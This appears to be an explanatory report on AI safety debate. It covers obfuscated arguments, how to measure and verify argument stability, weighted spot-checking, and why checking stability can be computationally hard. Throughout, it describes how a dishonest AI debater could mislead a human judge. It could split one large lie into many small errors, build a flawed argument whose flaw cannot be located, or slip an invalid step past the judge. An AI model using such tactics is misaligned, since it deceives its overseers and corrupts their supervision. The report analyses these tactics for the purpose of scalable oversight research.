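# Can a judge or protocol verify that a debated argument is stable?

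## Debate, subclaims and what makes an argument stable

AI safety debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards the system that the judge favours. In the recursive form of debate, the debaters break a large claim into smaller ones (subclaims) and narrow their dispute step by step until they reach a claim that the judge can settle alone. Such an argument is stable if small errors about the subclaims can change its conclusion only a little, and fragile if an error in one or a few subclaims can overturn it.

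Researchers have proved that an honest debater with limited computing power can win a recursive debate when its argument is stable, but they have no such proof for fragile arguments, and many correct arguments seem fragile. It would therefore be very useful if the judge or the protocol (the rules of the debate) could distinguish stable arguments from fragile ones.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the original debate game, which is zero-sum, in *AI safety via debate*. Two systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the hypothesis that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show whether this holds in a given setting.

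Their example of counting primes shows how recursion works. Alice states how many primes there are up to some large limit, and how many lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. Twenty rounds narrow the dispute from about a million numbers to one, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. The judge can therefore catch a false count by doing some addition and one primality test.

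The same thing can happen in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine one AI system submitting a large change to a program while another reviews it. The reviewer objects to the value one function returns. The first system traces through the function, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a software library, until they disagree only about which version of the library runs on the production machine, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

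The decomposition is the tree of subclaims, with q subclaims at each step and d levels, so a full tree has q^d claims at the bottom, called leaves. The judge rules only on leaves, and in a single debate on only one or a handful of them. Above the leaves, a combining rule determines whether a claim is true based on which of its subclaims are true. Often the rule is that all the subclaims must be true. For example, a long calculation is correct if both halves are correct.

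A useful debate protocol needs to be complete, meaning that an honest debater with a true claim can win, and sound, meaning that a dishonest debater does not benefit from arguing for a false one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines both properties precisely. If the claim is true, the honest debater must convince the judge with a probability above one half, whatever the opponent does and however much computing power the opponent has. If the claim is false, the judge must accept it with a probability below one half. The honest debater must do this within a fixed budget of computation, and the judge must use only a small number of human judgements.

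### Obfuscated arguments

That limit on computation causes problems for recursive debate. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations can use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. But their proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to identify which half of the range Alice miscounted. A real system may detect that the total is wrong without being able to locate the error.

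A dishonest debater can create this situation on purpose. Suppose x is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run fast tests that show x is not prime, but no published method can find the two primes in a feasible time for numbers of this size on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that x is prime. She splits the numbers between 1 and x into q intervals and makes a subclaim for each one, that it contains no factor of x. If every subclaim were true, x would be prime, so the combining rule is valid. Both debaters know that at least one subclaim is false, but neither can tell which. If Bob picks an interval at random, Alice splits it into q smaller ones and makes the same subclaim for each. Bob would have to factor x to be sure of picking a false subclaim.

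This is an obfuscated argument, a false argument that both debaters know contains a flaw but neither can locate it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after people playing the debaters kept running into it. They used a version of the factoring example with only two subclaims (no factor below some number X, no factor above it), and they did not think this example would defeat debate in practice. An honest debater could probably persuade the judge that finding factors is hard and testing for primality is easy, so a failure to find the flaw proves nothing. They were worried because they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and they saw no comparable way for an honest debater to persuade the judge in those cases.

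The factoring example also assumes that large numbers are hard to factor. An RSA key, like x here, is a product of two secret primes, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reported in November that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) covers rumors, so far without evidence, that an AI company has found a much faster way to factor. If the rumors proved true, debate theorists would need a different example, but the physics arguments would be as hard to pick apart as before.

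The main difficulty is that an honest argument can look the same to a judge as an obfuscated one. Suppose that Alice is right, and that her argument is long and needs every step to hold. A dishonest Bob can claim that it contains a mistake he can't locate. As in the factoring case, the judge then sees one debater vouching for a complicated argument and the other insisting that it has a hidden flaw. Spot checks hardly help, because every step of the honest argument is correct and so is almost every step of the obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checking would find its flaws. The argument must therefore be either small enough to search or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. They also thought that many important decisions aren't supported by either kind of argument.

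The doubly-efficient protocol of 2023 avoids obfuscated arguments by dropping recursion. The debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, which takes a great deal of work when the argument is long. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent, still lists obfuscated arguments among the limitations of debate. The prover-estimator protocol of 2025 keeps the recursion but has one debater, the prover, decompose the claim while the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the subclaims. An estimator that cannot find the flaw can then spread its doubt over all the places where the flaw might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this protocol is sound whether or not the argument is stable, but their proof of completeness requires a stable argument and a prover that can answer every subclaim in the tree.

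### The stability level

The July 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper, which replaced a mistaken earlier definition, measures the stability of each step of an argument with a single number, ρ (rho). Each step uses a rule to combine the answers to q subclaims into a conclusion. Suppose the answers start out correct, and random errors then make each one wrong with probability at most ε. ρ is the smallest number for which the conclusion flips with probability at most ρ times ε, so a lower ρ means a more stable step.

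The errors do not have to be independent, so the bound has to hold for every way in which they might cluster, including the most damaging one. The level depends on the sensitive sets, which are sets of subclaims whose answers, if all reversed together, reverse the conclusion. To calculate the level, we distribute the errors among those sets to flip the conclusion as often as possible, without letting any one subclaim be wrong with probability above ε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the result is a known mathematical quantity, fractional block sensitivity. It is at least 1 when the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, because all the errors in one sensitive set can occur together with probability ε.

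Three cases show how the number behaves.

Suppose first that the conclusion requires all nine subclaims to hold, and all nine do. A single error overturns the conclusion, so a second error at the same time does no further damage. In the worst case, no two errors occur together, so the nine chances of ε add up to a 9ε chance of a wrong conclusion, and the level is 9.

With a majority vote over the same nine true subclaims, overturning the conclusion takes at least five simultaneous errors. The average number of errors is at most 9ε, so the probability of overturning the conclusion is at most 9ε/5. Errors that always occur in random groups of five reach this bound exactly, so the level is 1.8.

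The paper's example is a drug for which two thirds of the studies are positive. Suppose eight of twelve studies are positive, and the rule is that the drug works if more than half are. Two errors among the eight would leave six positive studies, which is not a majority. Since there are eight possible errors and two are needed to change the result, the calculation is 8ε/2, so the level is 4. It would also be 4 with 120 or 1,200 studies, as long as two thirds were positive.

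| Combining rule and correct answers | Errors that overturn it | Level | Chance of a flip at ε = 1%, worst clustering | Same, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must hold; all nine do | 1 | 9 | 9% | 8.6% |
| Majority of nine; all nine true | 5 | 1.8 | 1.8% | about 1 in 80 million |
| Majority of twelve studies; eight positive | 2 | 4 | 4% | 0.26% |

The last two columns differ greatly for the majority votes but only slightly for the conjunction. Voting protects very well against scattered mistakes but only modestly against mistakes with a common cause. The level is based on the figure for mistakes with a common cause.

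A vote does not guarantee a low level either, because the level depends on the margin as well as the rule. If eleven studies out of twenty are positive, one error is enough to remove the majority and the level is 11, which is worse than for nine subclaims that must all hold. Researchers who pool medical studies often test their conclusion by dropping one study at a time, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this practice as related to their condition. It is a weaker test, because the conclusion about the drug with eight positive studies out of twelve survives the loss of any single study even though its level is 4.

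An honest debater needs a stable argument because a dishonest estimator can split one large lie into many small ones. Suppose that a conclusion requires all nine of its subclaims, that all nine are true, and that Bob gives each a probability of 90%, which is off by just ten percentage points. If his probabilities also imply that no two subclaims ever fail together, he gives the true conclusion a probability of 10%, yet Alice can show only a small error wherever she continues the debate. If the conclusion required only a majority of the subclaims, the same errors could not push its probability below 82%.

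A tree's combined level is the product of the levels of its layers, so it grows with depth. If each claim splits into nine subclaims that must all hold, three layers produce 729 leaves and a combined level of 729. Bob can then deny the top claim outright with about 0.14% doubt on each leaf, and no human judge can reliably tell 99.86% from certainty. If all three layers use majority votes instead, the combined level is about 5.8 and Bob needs roughly 17% doubt on each leaf, which a judge might notice.

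### Three things that "verifying stability" can mean

Verifying that an argument is stable could mean any of three checks, which differ a lot in difficulty. The drug example is enough to distinguish them.

The tolerance check uses the combining rule and the debater's claimed answers to calculate how much error the conclusion can absorb. In the drug example above, the debater claims that eight of the twelve studies are positive, so two errors would lose the majority, which gives level 4. This requires no knowledge of medicine and no reading of the studies.

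The truth check tests whether the claimed answers are correct, for example whether eight of the studies really were positive. The stability level is defined by the correct answers, but the judge sees only the claimed ones, and the two can give very different numbers. Suppose a majority vote over nine subclaims decides the conclusion, and Alice claims that all nine are true. The tolerance check returns 1.8 regardless of how many are actually true. If only five are true, the conclusion is right but the real level is 5, and if only four are true, the conclusion is wrong.

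The validity check tests the combining rule, for example whether a majority of positive studies shows that the drug works. That majority could mislead if the manufacturer never published the negative studies, or if eight papers all reanalyse the same group of patients and should count as one. The formal results rule out such doubts because Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a decomposition so that the rule, applied to correct answers, always yields the correct conclusion. In real debates, which lack this guarantee, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could state only true subclaims and still leave a misleading impression. They responded by letting the opponent dispute whether the subclaims support the conclusion, which they called meta-debate. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) raise a related worry in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, asking whether a human judge, given three pieces of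 evidence for a claim, could say accurately whether they are independent.

The factoring argument shows that the tolerance check can do little alone. All q subclaims must hold, so the argument's level at the claimed answers is q. A judge who rejected every argument with a high level would reject this one, but would also reject an honest mathematical proof of q steps, which has the same rule and the same level.

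### The two halves of the question

Verifying stability raises two questions. The first is whether an honest debater can prove to the judge that its argument is stable, with the resources available to both. If not, a protocol that requires such proof will reject true conclusions along with false ones, making debate less useful. The second is whether a dishonest debater can make a fragile or false argument appear stable. If so, a judge who scrutinizes an argument less because it appears stable will accept falsehoods, and debate becomes unsafe.

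In a comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes divided the hopes for dealing with obfuscated arguments along the same lines. One hope is that the problem seldom arises in practice, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Barnes thought it was easy to give counterexamples to the second possibility, though they were perhaps rare. The other hope is for a protocol that can determine whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. The judge could then also trust some large and fragile arguments, such as a long proof by someone who can see quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. Barnes had always regarded obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because soundness alone is easy to achieve if the judge ignores every argument that might be obfuscated.

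## What can be calculated about a single step

The tolerance check is the easiest of the three. When a step has few subclaims, a computer can find its exact stability level. The same calculation gives each subclaim a weight for how often to check it. If the combining rule is valid, random checks that follow those weights will expose a false conclusion with at least a known probability.

### The level as a linear program

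Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove in an appendix that a step's stability level is the solution to a linear program. Solving a linear program means making a sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other sums within fixed limits.

A dishonest debater spreads errors over the sensitive sets to flip a correct conclusion as often as possible, with a limit of ε on each subclaim. Suppose that the wrong subclaims are exactly those in the sensitive set B with probability ε × w_B. The debater then has to choose the weights w_B under these conditions:

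- No weight may be negative.
- For each subclaim, the weights of the sensitive sets that contain it may add up to at most 1.
- The total weight of all the sensitive sets should be as large as possible.

The limit on each subclaim keeps its chance of error within ε. The conclusion flips with probability ε times the total weight, so ρ is the largest possible total. ρ is also known as the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read. In that field, a "block" is a set of answers that change together.

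When nine true subclaims must all hold, each one is a sensitive set on its own and can have a weight of 1, for a total of 9. In a majority vote over nine true subclaims, the smallest sensitive sets are the groups of five. There are 126 such groups and each subclaim belongs to 70 of them, so each group can have a weight of 1/70, for a total of 126/70, or 1.8. Groups of six or more also flip the conclusion, but Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013) point out in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* that the calculation can ignore them. Any weight on a larger set can move to a smaller sensitive set inside it without breaking a limit.

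An older measure, plain block sensitivity, is the largest number of sensitive sets that can be chosen without any two sharing a subclaim. The majority vote over nine subclaims has a block sensitivity of 1, because any two groups of five overlap. That understates the danger, since overlapping groups of five can flip the conclusion with probability 1.8ε. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, state that when one rule feeds into another, the fractional measure of the combination is never more than the product of their separate values, while block sensitivity can exceed that product. A tree of subclaims is a stack of rules, so multiplying the fractional values of its layers gives an upper bound for the whole tree.

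The amount of computation needed depends on q, the number of subclaims. A rule for q yes-or-no answers has 2^q cases, which is 512 for nine subclaims, about a million for twenty and more than 10^30 for a hundred. Aaronson's *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties* gives a method for computing plain block sensitivity in time that grows as roughly the 2.3rd power of the number of cases. The method covers every combination of answers, whereas a judge needs the level only for the combination that the debater claims. A laptop can easily solve a linear program for nine subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a small, fixed q anyway, since their estimator has to give a probability for each of the 2^q combinations.

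If a rule only counts true subclaims, the level can be calculated without a linear program. When a conclusion requires at least k true subclaims and the debater claims that m are true, overturning it takes m − k + 1 errors, so the level is m/(m − k + 1). This formula is as easy to apply to a thousand studies as to nine. For more complicated rules with many subclaims, finding the level can be harder than answering the question under debate.

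The level also depends on which side of the question a debater takes. Suppose again that a conclusion requires all nine subclaims. If Alice argues that it holds, her argument has level 9. If she argues that it fails because the fourth subclaim is false, only an error about that subclaim can overturn her conclusion, so the level is 1. An argument that points to a specific flaw is therefore as stable as an argument can be. In the factoring example, a debater who knew a factor of x could show that x is not prime by naming the interval that contains the factor, then the smaller interval inside it, and so on, with level 1 at every step.

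### Weights on the subclaims

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on the subclaims instead of on the sets:

- No weight may be negative.
- In every sensitive set, the weights of the subclaims must add up to at least 1.
- The total weight of all the subclaims should be as small as possible.

Kulkarni and Tal call any weights that satisfy the first two conditions a fractional certificate. For nine subclaims that must all hold, each one needs a weight of 1, so the smallest total is 9. For the majority vote over nine true subclaims, a weight of 1/5 each is enough, because any five weights then add up to 1. The total is again 1.8.

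The two totals match in every case. One half of the proof takes a single line. Let w_B be any permitted weights on the sensitive sets and t_i any fractional certificate. Then

Σ_B w_B ≤ Σ_B w_B (Σ_{i in B} t_i) = Σ_i t_i (Σ_{B containing i} w_B) ≤ Σ_i t_i.

The first inequality holds because the weights of the subclaims in each sensitive set add up to at least 1, and the last holds because the weights of the sets that contain any one subclaim add up to at most 1. The total on the sets therefore cannot exceed the total on the subclaims. The largest possible total on the sets equals the smallest possible total on the subclaims by the duality theorem of linear programming, which Gilmer and colleagues use to show that fractional block sensitivity equals the smallest total of a fractional certificate.

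Any fractional certificate, even one that is not optimal, puts an upper limit on the level. A judge who receives one can confirm that every sensitive set weighs at least 1 without solving the linear program. For a majority vote, the judge does this by adding up the smallest weights in a group.

The weights need not be equal. Suppose Alice argues that a letter is authentic. Under her combining rule, the letter is authentic if its paper is old enough and at least five of eight handwriting comparisons match. She claims that the paper is old enough and all eight comparisons match. An error about the paper alone overturns the conclusion, so the claim about the paper needs a weight of 1. Overturning the conclusion through the handwriting takes four errors, so each comparison needs a weight of only 1/4. The weights add up to 1 + 8/4 = 3, which is the level.

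Equal weights would give a much higher total here. The paper would need a weight of 1, so everything else would also have a weight of 1, and the total would be 9. This matters for the single-prover protocols in *How to Avoid Debate*, which apply to computations whose result survives any errors in up to a fixed fraction of the answers, so that a verifier can spot-check answers at random. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this robustness condition is the special case of equal weights. If a result survives errors in any tenth of the answers, every sensitive set contains more than a tenth of them, so equal weights that total 10 are a fractional certificate and the level is at most 10. Alice's argument about the letter has a level of only 3, but it fails the robustness condition at any fraction from one ninth upwards.

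### How the weights find a wrong subclaim

Li and colleagues use the weights to choose which subclaim to check. Suppose the combining rule is valid and Alice's conclusion is false. Her claimed answers must produce her conclusion under the rule, or the judge can reject the step at once. Because the rule is valid, the correct answers would produce the opposite conclusion. Reversing exactly her wrong answers would therefore flip the conclusion, so the wrong subclaims form a sensitive set. This means their weights sum to at least 1, out of a total of ρ, and we know this without knowing which subclaims are wrong.

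Suppose Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. He picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the letter example, he would question the age of the paper a third of the time and each handwriting comparison a twelfth of the time. If the letter is a forgery and the rule is valid, either the paper is too new or at least four comparisons are wrong, so he has at least a one in three chance of picking a false claim. If he picked uniformly among the nine subclaims and only the one about the paper's age were false, his chance would be one in nine.

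No other way of picking a single subclaim has a better guarantee. Suppose the weights on the sensitive sets are optimal, and each set B is the set of wrong subclaims with probability w_B/ρ. The sets that contain any given subclaim have total weight at most 1, so each subclaim is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. Bob's chance of picking a wrong subclaim is therefore at most 1/ρ, however he picks. Aaronson's *Quantum Certificate Complexity* analyses much the same situation as a game in which one player chooses a position to inspect and the other chooses an input that disagrees with the claimed one.

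In a recursive debate, Bob's pick becomes the next claim under dispute. If it is wrong, Alice is again defending a false claim, and the same reasoning applies to how she decomposes it. After d levels, the debate reaches a false leaf with probability at least (1/ρ)^d. The judge can recognise a false leaf directly, so Alice loses.

A debate with four levels and nine subclaims at each step has 6,561 leaves. If every step is a majority vote and Alice claims that all nine subclaims are true, the chance of reaching a false leaf when her top claim is false is at least (5/9)^4, or about 9.5%. This is because each false claim above the leaves needs at least five false subclaims, so at least 625 leaves must be false. If all nine subclaims must hold at every step, the minimum chance falls to (1/9)^4, or about 0.015%, because a single false leaf is enough to make the top claim false.

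Alice may also claim that only some of the subclaims are true. If she claims that six of the nine are true, the weights are 1/2 on each of those six and 0 on the other three, and the level is 3. Bob can ignore the three she concedes. If the conclusion is false, at most four of the nine are true, so at least two of the six she claimed are false.

| Combining rule and claimed answers | Fewest lies if the conclusion is false | Level | Chance of reaching a false leaf over four levels | Debates for a 95% chance of catching Alice |
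|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine must hold; nine claimed true | 1 in 9 | 9 | 0.015% | about 19,700 |
| Majority of nine; five claimed true | 1 in 5 | 5 | 0.16% | about 1,900 |
| Majority of nine; six claimed true | 2 in 6 | 3 | 1.2% | about 240 |
| Majority of nine; nine claimed true | 5 in 9 | 1.8 | 9.5% | 30 |

The percentages are minimums, and they assume Alice makes the same kind of claim at every level. Catching her with 95% probability takes roughly 3 × ρ^d debates. For the conjunction, that is about three times the number of leaves, so the judge would do better to check every leaf once.

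Depth matters as much as the level of each step. With six steps of unanimous majority votes there are 531,441 leaves, and a debate still reaches a false one with a probability of about 1 in 34. But a low level at each step does not help if there are too many steps. If Alice splits each interval in the factoring argument into two instead of q, both halves must be free of factors, so each step has level 2, hardly more than the 1.8 of the majority vote. But for a 2,048-bit number she needs about 2,048 steps to get down to single numbers, and the chance of landing on a factor is 1 in a number with more than 600 digits. A judge who looked at one step at a time would see nothing unusual, although the combined level, ρ^d, shows that random checking is hopeless.

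The combined level quantifies Barnes and Christiano's condition that random checking would find an argument's flaws. Checking by weight does not require Bob to locate the flaw, or even to have an opinion about any particular subclaim. Li and colleagues contrast this with the original debate proof, in which Bob must work out which of Alice's subclaims is false, which may take far more work than she put into stating them.

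### Why the claimed answers are enough

The level is calculated from Alice's claimed answers rather than the correct ones, which might look like a loophole because she can claim whatever makes her argument seem most stable.

Suppose only four of the nine subclaims are true, so her conclusion fails under the majority rule. To defend it, she has to claim that at least five are true. If she claims exactly five, the level is 5 and one of the five is a lie. If she claims all nine, the level falls to 1.8, but five of the nine are lies. The more support she invents to look stable, the more false subclaims there are for Bob to find. His chance of picking one is exactly 1 divided by the level she has claimed, however much support she invents. Bob doesn't need to know the level at the correct answers, which is 5 here.

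If Alice is honest, the claimed answers are correct, so the level at the claimed answers equals the level at the correct ones. A stable argument then passes the tolerance check, every subclaim that Bob can pick is true, and Alice wins. The judge therefore needs the level at the correct answers only when the two levels are equal.

Aaronson set up the problem this way long before anyone applied it to debate. In his paper, a certificate is a claimed input, and the verifier reads a few positions of the actual input to look for a disagreement. The verifier must always accept if the claimed input is exactly right, and must reject at least half the time if the actual input would give a different result. If the claimed input is partly wrong but the result is right, the verifier may do anything.

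Debaters would often be in that remaining case. If Alice claims that all nine subclaims are true when only six are, her conclusion is correct under the majority rule. But Bob still has a one in three chance of picking a false subclaim at the first step, so Alice may lose the debate despite being right about the main question. The proof that an honest Alice wins therefore assumes that she can correctly answer every subclaim she states. That is hard for an AI system that is right about most things but not all. Such a system would do better to concede doubtful subclaims than to claim them. In this example, conceding the three false ones raises the level from 1.8 to 3 but leaves Bob no false subclaim to pick.

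### Which steps need checking

The tree in the example has 820 steps above the leaves. A single debate visits four of them, one at each level, and only those four need a tolerance check. Alice gains nothing by planning fragile steps, because she fails the check and loses if the debate reaches one, and the steps it doesn't reach don't affect the result.

Li and colleagues prove this by following one condition down the tree, that Alice has already lost or is now defending a false claim. If her main claim is false, the condition holds at the start. At each level it continues to hold with probability at least 1/ρ, whatever has happened so far and whatever strategy she uses. If it still holds at the bottom, she loses.

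Alice can therefore build the tree as the debate proceeds. In the example, she writes nine subclaims at each of four steps, 36 in all, and the judge rules on one leaf. Over thirty debates, she writes 1,080 subclaims and the judge rules on thirty leaves, compared with 6,561 leaves for a full check.

A debate protocol that works this way has to set a limit on the level before the debate starts, and Li and colleagues built theirs around such a limit.

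### The combining rule still needs a judge

The argument assumes that the combining rule produces the correct conclusion from the correct answers. If it doesn't, the wrong subclaims may not form a sensitive set, and there may be no wrong subclaims at all. Suppose a forger wrote the letter on old paper and copied the handwriting well. The paper is old enough and all eight comparisons match, so every subclaim is true, but the conclusion is false. The level is still 3, and Bob will find no false subclaim however many he checks.

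Li and colleagues deal with this by assuming that all parties agree on the combining rule before the debate and that a human can easily confirm that each use of it is valid. The rule may reject a step that is correct but hard to verify, and a debater who proposes such a step loses. This makes the protocol safer but excludes some correct arguments. In each debate of the example, a person must also make four validity judgements in addition to ruling on the leaf.

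When an argument is in ordinary language, the judge often has to work out what the rule is. Alice is more likely to write that the handwriting "largely matches" than to name a threshold. If she means that at least five of the eight comparisons match, her argument has level 3. If she means at least seven, two errors are enough to overturn it, each comparison needs a weight of 1/2, and the level is 5. Over four levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls from about 1.2% to 0.16%. A computer can do the arithmetic for either reading, but someone who understands the subject has to choose between them and decide whether matching handwriting on old paper is good evidence that a letter is authentic.

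Repeating the debate does not correct a judge's mistake about whether a step is valid. A dishonest debater needs to get only one invalid step past the judge, and can put it at the top of the tree, where every debate begins. If all the subclaims below it are true, even thirty debates would all end at true leaves, and none would expose the invalid step.

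## Proofs that checking stability can be harder than answering the question

A person can be sure of a conclusion without knowing how stable it is. Suppose a regulator approves strict-class medical devices only if they pass all nine safety tests, and ordinary-class devices if they pass most of them. One device has passed all nine, so the regulator must approve it whichever class it belongs to. If the device is in the strict class, the conclusion's stability level is 9, because any one wrong test result would overturn it. If it is in the ordinary class, the level is 2.6, because overturning the conclusion would take five wrong test results, or one wrong result together with an error about the class. Finding the level therefore requires classifying the device, which could be much harder than deciding whether to approve it.

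Alice could leave the class out of her argument, because nine passes are enough in either class. But her rule would then require all nine, and its level would be 9 even for an ordinary device.

Here the gap comes from missing information, but it can also come from the amount of computation needed, even when all the information is available. Complexity theorists compare problems by how quickly the time needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The stability problems below are hard in the sense that nobody knows a polynomial-time method for them.

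### Combining rules with many inputs

A computer can find the level of a step with nine subclaims almost at once. This gets harder when a rule has many inputs. Such a rule could be a circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that turns the answers to q subclaims into a conclusion. Evaluating a circuit with a million gates takes about a million operations, but deciding whether any set of wrong answers could change its output is as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true for some choice of true and false for its variables.

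Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP.

Suppose a formula F is false when all its variables are false. (Otherwise F is satisfiable and there is nothing left to decide.) Treat each variable as a subclaim that Alice says is false, and let her conclusion be that F is false. Evaluating F once confirms that her conclusion follows from her claimed answers. Reversing some of those answers overturns the conclusion if it makes F true, and some set of reversals does this exactly when F is satisfiable. A fast way to check whether any errors could overturn Alice's conclusion would therefore also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

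Even a rough estimate of the level is hard to compute. Suppose we make a hundred copies of F, each with its own variables, and add one more subclaim, y, which Alice also says is false. Her conclusion fails if y or any copy of F is true. If F is unsatisfiable, only an error about y can overturn the conclusion, so the level is 1. If F is satisfiable, every copy contains a sensitive set, and no two of these sets share a subclaim, so together with y they make the level at least 101. A fast way to tell a level of 1 from a level of 101 would therefore solve satisfiability, and more copies would widen the gap.

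Bob can still prove that a step is fragile, if he knows how, by listing sensitive sets with their weights. The judge then evaluates the rule once for each set. Bob never needs more than q sets, by a general property of linear programs. For the majority vote over nine true subclaims, nine groups of five are enough. These are subclaims 1 to 5, 2 to 6 and so on, returning to 1 after 9. Each group has a weight of 1/5 and each subclaim belongs to five groups, so the weights for each subclaim add up to 1, which is within the limit. The total weight of the nine groups is 1.8.

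Alice has no equally short way to prove that an arbitrary step is stable. She can give the judge a fractional certificate, but the judge must confirm that every sensitive set weighs at least 1, and there may be far too many sets to check. Deciding whether a level is at most a given number is therefore in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs.

### Decisions that more evidence could reverse

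In the circuit example, a computer can compute the conclusion quickly. For some questions, the answer itself is hard to compute, and checking whether further evidence would change it appears to be even harder.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them. Doctors and engineers use these networks to combine symptoms or sensor readings, and often act once the probability of a hypothesis reaches a threshold. The same-decision probability is the chance that they would make the same decision after observing more variables.

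*Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* (Chen, Choi and Darwiche, 2014) gives the example of a four-sensor intrusion detector that raises an alarm when the probability of an intrusion exceeds 55%. The probability is 60% if the two weakest sensors read positive and 74% if the two strongest do. The detector raises the alarm in both cases, but the same-decision probability is about 53% in the first and 100% in the second. After two weak positives, the detector would still raise the alarm only if the strongest sensor also read positive, whereas after two strong positives, no reading from the weak sensors could bring the probability below the threshold.

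The distance between the probability and the threshold can be a misleading guide to stability. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the network with a threshold of 50%. In one, the probability of an intrusion is 77.5% and the same-decision probability is 78.1%. In the other, the probability of an intrusion is only 59.9%, but no further reading could reverse the decision. A judge who took confidence as a sign of stability would wrongly rank the first decision as more stable.

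The decision itself belongs to the class PP. *Motivating explanations in Bayesian networks using MAP-independence* (2022) describes PP as the problems where a randomised polynomial-time computation accepts with probability above one half if the answer is yes, and at most one half if it is no. The standard example is deciding whether more than half of all assignments make a formula true. The probability can be so close to one half that repeating the computation a reasonable number of times does not reveal the answer.

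Computing the same-decision probability directly means going through every possible set of further findings, working out the decision for each, and adding up the probabilities of the sets that leave the current decision unchanged. Each decision is a PP problem, and so is adding up the results. The task therefore belongs to PP^PP, the class of problems that a PP computation can solve if it can get the answer to any PP problem in a single step. Choi, Xue and Darwiche proved in 2012 that the task is complete for PP^PP, meaning that it is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) lists PP for the probability of a hypothesis and PP^PP for the same-decision probability. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so the gap in difficulty is between the best known methods for the two problems.

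The contrast is clearer in a naive Bayes network, where each piece of evidence bears on the hypothesis separately. A computer can reach the decision by adding up the weights of the evidence. Chen and colleagues prove that computing the same-decision probability is NP-hard even in these networks, meaning it is at least as hard as satisfiability.

Their proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Each number becomes a test that nobody has run yet, whose result moves the total weight of evidence up or down by that number. The total starts at 0, and the decision is to act if it reaches 1. Reversing every result gives an equally likely combination with the opposite total, so if no combination adds up to 0, the probability of acting is exactly one half. If the numbers can be split evenly, as 1, 2 and 3 can, some combinations add up to 0 and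 the probability is lower. Anyone who could compute this probability would therefore know whether an even split exists.

The splitting problem is hard only when the numbers have very many digits. If people grade evidence on a scale of, say, one to ten, a computer can keep track of all possible totals and find the probability quickly.

Chen and colleagues also built an exact method that works through the unobserved variables one at a time. It abandons a branch as soon as the remaining variables can no longer affect the decision there. They tested it on real networks with a limit of twenty minutes:

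| Network | Unobserved variables | Combinations | Time to try them all | Time with the exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 65,536 | 21 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Nav | 20 | about 1.6 million | 643 seconds | 0.18 seconds |
| Fire | 24 | about 16.8 million | over 20 minutes | 0.51 seconds |
| Chess | 30 | about 1.6 billion | over 20 minutes | 15.5 seconds |

On artificial networks with 100 variables, the method solved more than 70% of cases within two hours, while trying every combination solved none. The method was fastest when the initial probability was far from the threshold. The hardness proofs concern the worst case, and many of these networks were much easier.

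The same-decision probability is a less strict measure than the stability level used in debate. It weights each possible finding by how likely it is, whereas the stability level is based on errors clustering in the most damaging way.

### Conclusions that new facts could overturn

Researchers on formal argumentation use a stricter test, calling a conclusion stable only if no further information, however unlikely, could change its status. This test has a practical use at the Dutch police, who receive about 40,000 complaints of trade fraud a year, according to Odekerken, Borg and Bex in *Estimating Stability for Efficient Argument-based Inquiry*. An automated intake system asks people about their purchase and must detect when further answers would make no difference.

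Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, study such systems in ASPIC+, a formal framework in which facts and rules of thumb combine into arguments that can defeat one another. In one example, a web shop's address resembles that of a popular shop. The system has one rule for concluding from the resemblance that the address is a deliberate misspelling, and another for concluding from the misspelling that the shop is deceptive. With no other facts, the system accepts that the shop is deceptive.

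That conclusion is not yet stable. The system would drop it if investigators found that the address is the company's real name. If they found that the shop has a registered trustmark, there would be an equally strong argument on each side and the system would accept neither. Once investigators have confirmed that the address is a misspelling and that the shop has no trustmark, no further finding could change the conclusion.

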